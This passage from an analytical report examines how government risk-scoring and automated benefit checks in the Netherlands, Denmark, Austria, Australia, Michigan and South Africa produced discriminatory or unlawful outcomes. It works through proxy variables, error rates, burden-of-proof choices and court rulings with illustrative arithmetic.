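From 2015 to 2019, 21% of the parents whom officials checked after the model selected them were not Dutch, compared with 4% of all recipients. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because officials did not check every high-scoring application. Even so, the concentration of foreign parents clearly did not depend on the nationality variable alone. When France removed lone parenthood from its model, the effect was similarly small.

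One of the remaining variables, the number of years since the state had activated a person's citizen service number, was an obvious stand-in for nationality. Residents need this number for dealings with public bodies. In its privacy assessment, the department stated that the variable's purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Half of the childcare applicants the model selected had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years.

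How much such a variable matters depends on how strongly it affects selection and how much more common the feature is in one group than in another. If selection depends only on whether people have the feature, then:

gap between groups = (s₁ − s₀) × (q₁ − q₂)

Here the agency selects a share s₁ of people with the feature and a share s₀ of people without it. A share q₁ of the first group and q₂ of the second group have the feature. Suppose that 60% of foreign parents but only 2% of Dutch parents have a recent number, and that the agency checks 10% of people with a recent number and 1% of the rest. It then checks 6.4% of foreign parents and 1.2% of Dutch parents without using anyone's nationality. The gap is (0.10 − 0.01) × (0.60 − 0.02), or 5.2 percentage points.

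The formula also implies that an agency can narrow the gap by reducing the variable's influence on selection or by replacing it with one that differs less between the groups. Either change may make the predictions worse. In a model with dozens of variables, removing one may also do little to narrow the gap. The minister explained in 2021 that when the department withdrew a variable, the weights of related ones shifted.

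Some of the concentration probably had other causes. The 2022 analysis points out that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. If foreign parents are poorer or more often single, a model can select more of them even without a variable that reveals when they arrived. The analysts could not separate these causes, because the variables and their weights changed too often and influenced one another. They recommended random samples and control groups for future models.

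### DUO's checks on student grants

DUO's risk profile did not include nationality. In the Netherlands, students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home, so some have a reason to register a false address. DUO decided whom to investigate using a simple set of rules, written by people, with three variables: type of education, age and distance to the parents' home. Vocational students got higher risk scores than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and those living near their parents higher than those living further away. Investigators might then visit the address of a student selected this way.

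Distance from the family home is plausibly linked to the offence, since a student whose official address is three streets away could easily still be sleeping at home. But a student may also rent a room nearby to help look after younger siblings or to stay close to a job. The link between vocational education and the offence is much less obvious.

Students with a migration background are more often in vocational education and more often live close to their parents. Several modest differences of this kind can add up to a large one. Suppose DUO checks only vocational students under 21 who live near their parents, and that the features are unrelated within each group:

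| | No migration background | Migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the larger grant | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| In vocational education | 20% | 40% |
| Near their parents | 10% | 25% |
| Under 21 | 30% | 30% |
| With all three features | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Students checked | 480 | 600 |

These figures are invented, but they show how the profile works. No single feature is more than two and a half times as common among students with a migration background as among other students, yet students with a migration background are five times as likely to face a check. They make up a fifth of the students and account for more than half of the checks. The age feature doesn't affect the ratio here because it is equally common in both groups.

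In March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised after an outside investigation found that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. This finding did not depend on whether anyone at DUO meant to target them. That November, the government announced that it would repay students who had lost grants or paid fines after checks based on the profile.

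### Danish models of households and foreign ties

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), pays child allowances, pensions, housing support and several other benefits, which a company called ATP administers on its behalf. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes how their Joint Data Unit links public registers that cover millions of residents. The data cover recipients and other members of their households, and include citizenship, place of birth, family relationships, moves, income and the condition of people's homes. By 2019 the agency was reportedly using about 60 models to list people for investigation.

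The agency uses one model, Really Single, to look for people who claim to be single but may have a partner. It uses another, Model Abroad, to look for people who may have moved to another country while still receiving Danish benefits. The agency has a legitimate reason to check for both, because living with a partner or leaving the country can change what a person is entitled to, but there is a dispute about what it treats as evidence.

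Really Single treats unusual living arrangements as a sign of risk. Amnesty International warns that this could affect married people who live apart because of a disability, older couples with separate homes, and households with several generations, which are common in migrant communities. An arrangement that is common within a minority can be rare in the country as a whole. Suppose three generations live together in 2% of 900 majority households and 20% of 100 minority households. That is 38 households, fewer than 4% of the total, so a model may treat the arrangement as unusual. Minority households would be ten times as likely to have this feature, even if three-generation families are no more likely than others to hide a partner.

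Model Abroad uses foreign ties more directly, identifying groups of recipients with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area and prioritising them for investigation. A person with relatives in Turkey may therefore come under more suspicion than someone with equally close relatives in Sweden, although both could move abroad without telling the agency. The agency might argue that it can check moves within Europe more easily, but it would need to show that the difference in risk or available information justifies the distinction.

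The system's use of citizenship and of ties outside the European Economic Area is documented, but the claim that Really Single selects more disabled people or migrant families is an inference from its design. Amnesty International itself writes of a "heightened risk" of algorithmic discrimination. Confirming the inference would require comparing selection rates and the results of investigations across groups, as journalists did with the Swedish parental benefit model.

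According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad did not involve fraud. This high false discovery rate places a heavy burden on recipients, but it does not prove that the model is useless or biased. If only 1% of recipients committed this kind of fraud, checking the cases the model flagged would find it ten times as often per case as checking at random. Some of the cases without fraud may also have involved honest errors that led to a repayment.

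GIJN's *How We Did It* notes that the Danish authorities rejected parts of the study. UDK replied that using citizenship as a parameter does not count as processing sensitive personal data. Amnesty disagrees because citizenship can reveal a person's ethnicity or migration status. Even if UDK is right about data protection law, its answer does not address whether the model treats people fairly. The disagreement has continued, and Amnesty International (2026) named the Danish and Dutch systems again in June, when it published an assessment of risk profiling under international human rights law.

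### Measuring an effect without data on the trait

If an agency deletes nationality or ethnicity from its records as well as from its model, it can no longer easily check whether other variables act as proxies for them. The Dutch analysts could compare 21% with 4% only because the department still recorded who had Dutch nationality.

Even those figures miss many people who may have been affected, because they count naturalised parents and Dutch-born parents of Moroccan descent as Dutch. If the model selected such parents unusually often, their checks would be included in the Dutch group's total, and the comparison would understate any disadvantage linked to migration background.

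Records of second nationalities could have revealed part of this. In 2018 the department still held them for 1.4 million people, but it did not need them to pay benefits, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that keeping them for Dutch citizens was unlawful. By April 2020 the department had deleted nearly all of them from its benefits system. The ruling was reasonable given how the department had used nationality, but the deletion removed information that could have helped an auditor.

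An agency can avoid some of this conflict if another body holds the sensitive data. In the DUO case, the national statistics office supplied group totals on students' origins, so DUO did not need to record each student's origin. This works well for large groups, but the totals for small ones, such as young mothers from one country, may be too uncertain to reveal a difference or so small that they identify individuals.

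Amnesty wants the Danish authorities to stop using citizenship and nationality data and to let outsiders audit their algorithms. If the ban covered every use, auditors would struggle to measure discrimination by nationality. In 2021, Amnesty made a more precise recommendation to the Dutch government, calling for a ban on nationality, ethnicity and their proxies in risk scoring, which would still let auditors use such data to test the results. But a strict ban on proxies would be hard to apply, because income, household size and distance from one's parents can all correlate with origin, and an agency needs some of these facts to calculate a benefit.

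## Austria's sorting of jobseekers into three groups

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), used sex, citizenship and care duties to estimate who would find work, while the Dutch and Danish agencies used nationality and family circumstances to decide whom to suspect. The AMS planned to use its estimates to ration training and other support.

AMS began developing its model, AMAS, in 2016 and announced the roll-out in October 2018. After a pilot, advisers were supposed to use it for all jobseekers from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it before then. By the time a court lifted the ban in 2025, AMS had deleted the data and given up the project.

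### Two predictions and three groups

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) describes the two predictions AMAS made about each jobseeker. The short-term prediction was the chance of being employed for at least 90 days in the seven months after registering. The long-term prediction was the chance of being employed for at least 180 days in 24 months.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
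|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Fewer measures, quick placement |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most support, including costly training |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Accounts differ |

According to Achterhold and colleagues, AMS would have passed the low group to outside providers and given it none of AMS's own support measures. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on court documents, reports that this group would have kept access to 90–95% of measures and lost only expensive specialist training. The second account is more specific and describes a much milder policy. Either way, AMS meant to concentrate its most expensive help on the middle group.

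The short-term target favours people who find work quickly, even if the job doesn't last. Someone who works a three-month season and is then unemployed again counts as a success, while someone who finds a permanent job after five months counts as a failure because only about 60 days of it fall within the period.

AMS wanted support to go to the people who would benefit most. Concentrating it on the middle group makes sense if the high group will find work anyway and the low group won't find it even with help. Suppose a course has these effects:

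- High group: 80% find work without it and 83% with it, so 100 places lead to 3 extra jobs
- Middle group: 45% and 60%, or 15 extra jobs
- Low group: 15% and 20%, or 5 extra jobs

On these figures, AMS should train the middle group. But if the course raised the low group's chance from 15% to 35%, it would produce 20 extra jobs there, and the policy would be wrong even by its own standard. AMAS could not distinguish these cases because it predicted whether people would find work, not how much a course would help them. Its predictions also depended on advisers continuing to distribute support as they had in the past.

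An agency may have another reason to neglect people who are hard to place. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) cites research on employment agencies in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Their most important performance measure was how quickly and sustainably jobseekers returned to work. An agency judged this way does better by spending its money on people who are already likely to find work.

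### What raised and lowered a jobseeker's score

In a ruling on the ban, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, listed the model's variables: age group, sex, citizenship (by group of countries), education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and how long AMS had been handling the case. AMAS did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing, which were left to the advisers.

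AMS published a logistic regression as a simplified version of its actual method, which it has not fully disclosed. In the main formula, being a woman and being a citizen of a non-EU country both lowered the short-term chance. Care duties counted only for women. AMS used separate versions of the model for some groups, and the version for people under 25 treated sex differently. These are some of its coefficients:

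| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| Care duties (women only) | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| Health impairment | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| Aged 20–24, compared with under 20 | +0.29 | 1.34 |
| Vocational school, compared with basic schooling | +1.10 | 3.00 |
| At least one earlier supportive measure | −0.48 | 0.62 |

This version had no coefficient for citizenship. Achterhold and colleagues describe the coefficients as base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, but that would mean vocational school multiplies the odds of finding work by more than 12. Natural logarithms are more plausible, so the odds ratios above are based on them.

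A 22-year-old man who finished vocational school, does production work and lives in a region with a coefficient of −0.40 has a raw score of −0.30 (the starting value) + 0.29 + 1.10 − 0.07 (for production work) − 0.40 = 0.62, which converts to a chance of 65%. With the same profile, a woman without care duties scores 0.82, or 69%, and a mother scores −0.23, or 44%.

Only the woman without children is therefore in the high group, which gets the least support. The man and the mother are both in the middle group. A father would also score 65%, even if he were raising a child alone. Care duties may have little effect on the average man's employment, but because the model never records them for men, it can't identify the fathers whose employment they do affect.

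Past support also lowers the score, probably because advisers gave it to people who were already struggling to find work. The coefficient doesn't show that the support did harm.

### The model as a mirror of the labour market

A common defence of such models is that they only describe the labour market. If employers turn mothers away, fewer mothers will have jobs in the records, and an accurate model will give mothers lower scores. The model did not cause this discrimination. Removing sex and care duties from the model's inputs could even hurt mothers, because it would overestimate their chances and might put some of them in the high group.

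On this view, AMS can compensate through its rules for distributing support, and Austrian law gave it grounds to do so. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's ruling, AMS must be economical but must also ensure that people at particular risk of unemployment are offered suitable support.

Critics objected that AMAS reflected past discrimination in the labour market. The objection is much more serious when the score determines who gets help. Employers' prejudice lowers a woman's score, the low score keeps her off a course, and without the course she is less likely to find work. The next version of the model is then trained on data that includes her unemployment. Every prediction may be accurate, so evidence of accuracy does not answer the objection. The subtitle of Allhutter and colleagues' paper, *How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*, also points to the policy behind the model.

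Under AMS's policy, a lower score could lead to more help or less. If discrimination reduces a woman's short-term chance from 68% to 64%, she moves from the high group to the middle one and gains access to more support. If it reduces another woman's long-term chance from 27% to 23%, she moves from the middle group to the low one and loses access to costly training.

The overall effect on a group depends on the policy as well. Suppose AMS has 100 training places for 100 mothers and 100 other jobseekers, whom the model sorts as follows:

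| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Others | 30 | 60 | 10 |

If AMS gives every place to the middle group, mothers get 40 places and the others get 60. If it serves the low group first and divides the remaining 40 places evenly among the middle group, mothers get 66 and the others get 34, even though the model and its scores are the same.

Employment services in some countries give priority to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, which changes the effect of a biased error. Achterhold and colleagues cite a study of a model at the Flemish employment service in Belgium that more often predicted long-term unemployment for people of non-Belgian origin, disabled people and older people. Wrongly receiving a high-risk rating does a jobseeker little harm where the rating brings extra help, but under a policy like Austria's it could keep them off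 a course.

Some training courses may not help a jobseeker whom employers reject because of her age or her children, as a defender of AMS's policy could point out. That is a reason to offer her a different kind of help, such as a subsidised job, which AMS also provides, but it doesn't justify spending less on her.

The comparison with a mirror also understates how many choices shaped the scores. AMS decided to count 90 days of work as success and to consider care duties only for women. Different decisions would have produced different scores from the same labour market.

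### A test on young jobseekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the version for under-25s from its published coefficients and tested it on real jobseekers, using a 2014 Vienna survey linked to official employment records. The data included 678 people under 25, and they kept 30% of them, about 200, for the main test. AMS did not allow young adults to be placed in the low group, so the model sorted them only into the high and middle groups.

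It chose correctly for 67% of them. The rates in the study imply roughly the following result for every 100 jobseekers:

| | Found work | Did not find work |
|---|---|---|
| High group | 5 | 5 |
| Middle group | 28 | 62 |

Most of the 33 errors involved people who would have been offered support but found work anyway. These errors cost AMS money. The five people wrongly placed in the high group would have missed out on help they needed.

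An accuracy of 67% is also little or no improvement over putting everybody in the middle group, since only about a third of these jobseekers found work within the target.

Half of the people in the high group did not find work, although all of them scored above 66%. According to AMS's documentation, 73% of such predictions were correct. Only about 20 people in the test were in the high group, so the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers found similar results when they used all 678. The model may also have been less accurate for young people in Vienna than for those elsewhere.

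Nearly everyone the model wrongly placed in the high group was a woman, though the numbers are again small, at about 17 women and two men. In the test data, about 39% of women and 30% of men met the target for finding work. The study's figures imply that the model greatly exaggerated this modest difference, putting about 21% of women but fewer than 2% of men in the high group.

In the version for young people, the coefficient for women is positive, and the harm comes from overrating women who then receive less support. The main formula, which covers a different age group, has a negative coefficient for women. This suggests that it would underrate them, but the study doesn't show whether AMAS overrated or underrated women over 25.

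A gender coefficient is a poor guide to how AMS treats women, because it compares them with men who are alike in every other recorded respect. AMS's groups also depend on how women and men differ in education, health and care duties. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may take more short-term jobs. If so, the 90-day target makes their prospects look better than they are.

### Correcting the bias

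The researchers tried several ways to reduce the gap between women and men. One method adjusts the finished predictions by setting a separate threshold for each sex, so that error rates become similar. When they applied it to AMAS, the difference between the shares of women and men placed in the high group fell from 19 percentage points to 2.

They conclude that most corrections improved fairness without compromising performance, which is rather generous. Separate thresholds spread the errors more evenly between the sexes and reduced the accuracy of AMAS only from 67% to 64%, but the share of people without work who were wrongly placed in the high group rose from 7% to 11%. About seven in every 100 jobseekers would have missed out on support they needed, up from five.

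The researchers also trained a new logistic regression on the Vienna data, which was 69% accurate but had an even larger gap of 30 points. Reweighting the training cases, the method Amsterdam had used, reduced the gap to 10 points and the accuracy to 66%. The test group was so small that a drop of three points could easily be chance. The models also had little accuracy to lose, since neither did much better than putting everyone in the middle group.

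### Five years in the courts

On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021. It argued that profiling jobseekers creates "informational added value", meaning new information about a person, and that a law would have to permit this explicitly. It also believed that AMAS breached Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority considered them non-binding and feared that advisers with shorter appointments would routinely adopt the score.

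The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It ruled that the law on the employment service already allowed AMS to use the data, and that advisers, not the software, made the decisions.

The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which agreed with AMS that the law specified the data and AMS's task clearly enough and did not have to mention the algorithm. But two weeks before the ruling, in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had decided in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same reasoning to AMAS and held that if the score largely determined a jobseeker's group, an adviser's formal power to change it would not make the system lawful. The lower court had not established how much weight advisers gave to other information, so it had to hear the case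 again.

On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, were trained to judge what the model missed, and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and AMS monitored whether advisers accepted scores too readily.

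These are substantial safeguards, but AMAS never came into compulsory use, so nobody knows how often advisers would have changed a score. If they had changed one in 20, the model would still have determined the group of 95% of jobseekers. The dispute also concerned data protection, so it did not settle whether AMS could fairly give less help to people with the lowest chances.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, but no such appeal appears to have been reported.

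VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that, before AMS won in court, the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said the agency would not revive the model and that today "one would probably use AI" instead of regression.

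## Income rules in automated checks in Australia, Michigan and South Africa

Austria's employment service estimated its scores from the records of past jobseekers. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and South Africa have run automated checks using rules that officials wrote rather than rules learned from past cases. Australia's check produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, Michigan's produced tens of thousands of mistaken fraud findings, and a court has struck down much of South Africa's. In all three places, a large part of the problem was how the agency defined income and who had to prove its figure wrong.

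### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Under Australian law, people's benefit payments depend on what they actually earn each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had reported with figures from the tax office, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the software divided them evenly among the fortnights. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment approving compensation for the victims, calls this method income averaging.

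Take someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The yearly total is A$26,000, so averaging records A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned:

benefit = 600 − 0.5 × income, but never less than zero

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a fortnight without work | A$0 | A$1,000 |
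| Benefit due in that fortnight | A$600 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 such fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,300 |

If the person claimed only while out of work, they received A$7,800 and were entitled to all of it, but the software would still calculate a debt of A$6,500.

Counting the working fortnights as well would still leave a false debt of A$5,200, even though averaging would credit the person with A$100 for each of those fortnights, when they were due nothing. With this benefit, averaging is certain to give the right total only if someone claims all year and never earns more than A$1,200 in a fortnight, the income at which the benefit reaches zero. For example, a person whose fortnightly income alternates between A$400 and A$800 is due A$7,800 a year by either method. The false debts therefore fall mainly on people who move in and out of work.

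Students are an obvious example. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that the Australian tax year, which begins in July, doesn't coincide with the academic year. If a student receives a benefit until November and then starts a full-time job, averaging spreads wages from the job back over the months of study.

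### Who had to explain the difference

The department first asked the recipient to explain a mismatch, and recorded a debt only if the recipient did not provide enough information. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Comparing the two sets of records was a reasonable way to look for overpayments, but the law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, which it did not have. The department treated its own estimate as correct until the recipient disproved it. According to a summary of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme's checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier.

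Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. According to the commission's finding, quoted in the judgment, government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015, two ministers received a paper saying the law would need to change. The proposal that reached cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

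The royal commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It continued the scheme despite many tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt.

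A first settlement in 2021 gave victims about A$112 million. The commission then brought out thousands of documents, which lawyers used to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court ruled on that claim, because the government settled again. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. The compensation therefore works out at an average of A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission.

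Under the settlement, most people who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who never repaid money have to show that the debt caused them a loss to receive the lower payment of A$1,000. Those who want more can ask for an individual assessment, and the last of these payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

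Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used similar rules to decide something more serious, whether a claimant had committed fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), issued these findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion in a lawsuit brought by claimants, describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It worked like this:

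1. MiDAS found a difference between an employer's wage records and what the claimant had reported.
2. It issued a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online, or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, it recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency.
4. If the claimant did reply, certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
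5. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it began to collect the money from tax refunds and then wages.

MiDAS could not determine intent and treated a failure to reply as evidence of it, though many people had good reasons not to reply. The software reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. In some cases, it failed to send the questionnaire at all, according to another opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The form also did not warn claimants that the agency would treat a missing reply as fraud.

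Some of this was deliberate policy. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. CSG also advised the agency to explain the accusation clearly on the form and have an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but the agency did not follow this more cautious advice.

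CSG had also recommended spreading earnings over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. Suppose someone earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The wages average $300 a week over the 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have concealed $300 in each of the seven weeks without work.

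Averaging wages over a whole quarter was a common cause of false fraud findings in Michigan. The state Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and it had averaged wages this way in 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

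### Which cases the 93% covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first review of cases that the software had decided without staff. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. Gilman applies the 93% rate to all of the more than 40,000 people the system accused, but the agency's numbers don't support that.

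The agency then reviewed the rest. It published the results in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Cases | Number | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
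| Full review: all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

In May 2017 the agency said about 40,000 people were involved, but the full review counted 49,910. That figure excludes another 4,955 cases that claimants had already settled through appeals.

In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the claimant could still owe money. In cases based on averaged wages, the agency now reversed its finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have worked in the weeks they claimed for, so the error rate partly depends on whom the reviewers expected to provide evidence.

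The agency withdrew a smaller share of the findings that involved an investigator, though still more than four in ten. This difference is weak evidence that investigators prevented mistakes, because the agency had not assigned cases to them at random and staff used the same decision rules as the software.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gained financially from fraud accusations. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest in the agency's contingency fund had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. The agency later began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2023, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach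 in early April* (2023). Michigan has also banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

### The burden of proof as a choice about errors

When someone doesn't reply to an agency's letter, the agency has to assume either that they were overpaid or that they weren't. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 were overpaid and 700 were not, and 40% of each group don't reply. If the agency records a debt for everyone who doesn't reply, 280 of those debts will be wrong. If it closes their cases instead, it avoids those errors, but 120 people keep money they should return.

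The choice resembles the choice of a threshold for a risk score. Let q be the share of silent people who really did what the agency suspects, M the harm of missing one of them, and F the harm of a false finding. Treating silence as proof does less harm only if:

q × M > (1 − q) × F

In the example, q is 30%, so an agency should treat silence as proof of a debt only if it considers missing an overpayment at least 2.3 times as bad as raising a false debt.

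Michigan upheld about 15% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone. Not all of those claimants had been silent, but if roughly 15% of silent claimants had committed fraud, a missed fraud would have to be almost six times as bad as a false accusation to justify treating silence as fraud. That is hard to defend, because the penalties for a false accusation could cost a claimant more than a missed fraud cost the state. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the lawsuit, faced a penalty of $28,380, four times her alleged overpayment of $7,095.

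It can be sensible to ask claimants for the evidence, because they know when they worked and may still have their payslips, while an agency may struggle to get the same facts from an employer. This argument is much stronger for last month's wages than for a job several years ago. It also assumes that the letter arrived and explained what the agency suspected. An agency that phones people or writes again can put more weight on continued silence, because fewer of those who still don't reply will have missed the letter.

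### Any deposit as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks their details against government databases and checks their bank accounts for incoming money. The income limit is R624 a month. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check prevailed if it contradicted the databases.

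The regulations exclude anyone who receives "income or financial support" above the limit but do not define either term. SASSA has counted any deposit towards the limit. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit could be a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. If a woman earns R300 from odd jobs and borrows R400 for food, her account shows R700 and she loses that month's grant, though she has to pay the R400 back.

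Transfers within a family can count twice. If a man earns R650 and sends it all to his sister, both accounts show R650 coming in. Both people are then over the limit, although they have only R325 each to live on.

South Africa tests each month's income separately, so its rule makes nearly the opposite mistake to Australia's. Someone who receives a single gift of R700 in six months would keep the grant if income were averaged, because R117 a month is well below the limit. A long period hides the months in which people have nothing and a short one gives a single payment too much weight, so an agency's choice of period determines whose irregular income counts against them.

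It is uncertain how many people the bank check excludes. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Wits University attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the same regulations also reduced the income limit to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 only after another lawsuit. A 2021 study that the judgment cites found that some employment records in the databases were one or two years out of date, and estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

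Applicants also had little chance of correcting a mistake. They could appeal online, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence that was not in their original application. Someone who learned only from the refusal that SASSA had counted a loan as income could not produce the loan agreement. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

### The court case over the grant

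The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in the High Court. They asked it to limit "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to other regular payments to which a person is legally entitled. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that Judge Leonard Twala ruled in their favour in January 2025. He declared the regulations behind the bank and database checks invalid, along with several others, and ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. He agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and must not deliberately exclude people who qualify.

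The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of what a person receives. It argued that the state may ask about gifts and loans because the constitution promises help only to people who cannot support themselves. It also argued that a wider right of appeal would correct mistakes.

The Treasury's argument is somewhat persuasive for regular gifts. A man whose brother sends him R2,000 every month is better off than a man who gets no such help, yet both would qualify under the groups' definition. The groups reply that people who depend on charity, which can stop at any time, are not supporting themselves. The Treasury and the groups disagree about whether relatives or the state should be the first to help, and better bank data would not settle that. Loans are a much simpler case, because borrowing R400 does not make anyone better able to support themselves.

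The Treasury also said that ignoring loans and gifts could cost up to R60 billion a year, enough to pay R370 a month to about 13.5 million more people. With the current 8 million recipients, that would make about 21.5 million, more than the 18.3 million people the government estimated to be under the income limit. The real cost is therefore probably lower, unless many people now over the limit live mainly on gifts.

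Paying the grant to all 18.3 million people the government believed to be eligible would cost about R81 billion a year, but the 2024–25 budget was R33.6 billion, enough for fewer than half of them. The groups allege that the government used procedural barriers to stay within that budget, and the Treasury denies any improper purpose. The government could have paid everyone less or openly set stricter conditions. Instead, the checks kept the number of recipients down without a public decision about which eligible people would not be paid.

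The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government said expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year, and that judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones or internet access. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not given judgment by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and postponed a decision on a permanent basic income policy until the court rules.

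### What machine learning would have changed

None of these three systems learned from training data to predict a target, so they could not have the faults that came from Rotterdam's selective labels or from using health spending in place of illness. But officials still had to define categories such as income, choose the period over which to measure it, and decide which mistakes to tolerate and who should provide evidence. An agency faces these choices whether it writes a formula by hand or estimates one from data.

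One advantage of fixed rules is that people can find some of their faults by reading them. Australian government lawyers saw the problem with income averaging before Robodebt had produced any debts. With a learned model, an agency usually needs data on selections and outcomes to discover, for example, that lone parents rank unusually high. But Robodebt ran for more than four years after the lawyers' warning, so a rule that insiders can understand doesn't protect people if those insiders are free to ignore its faults.

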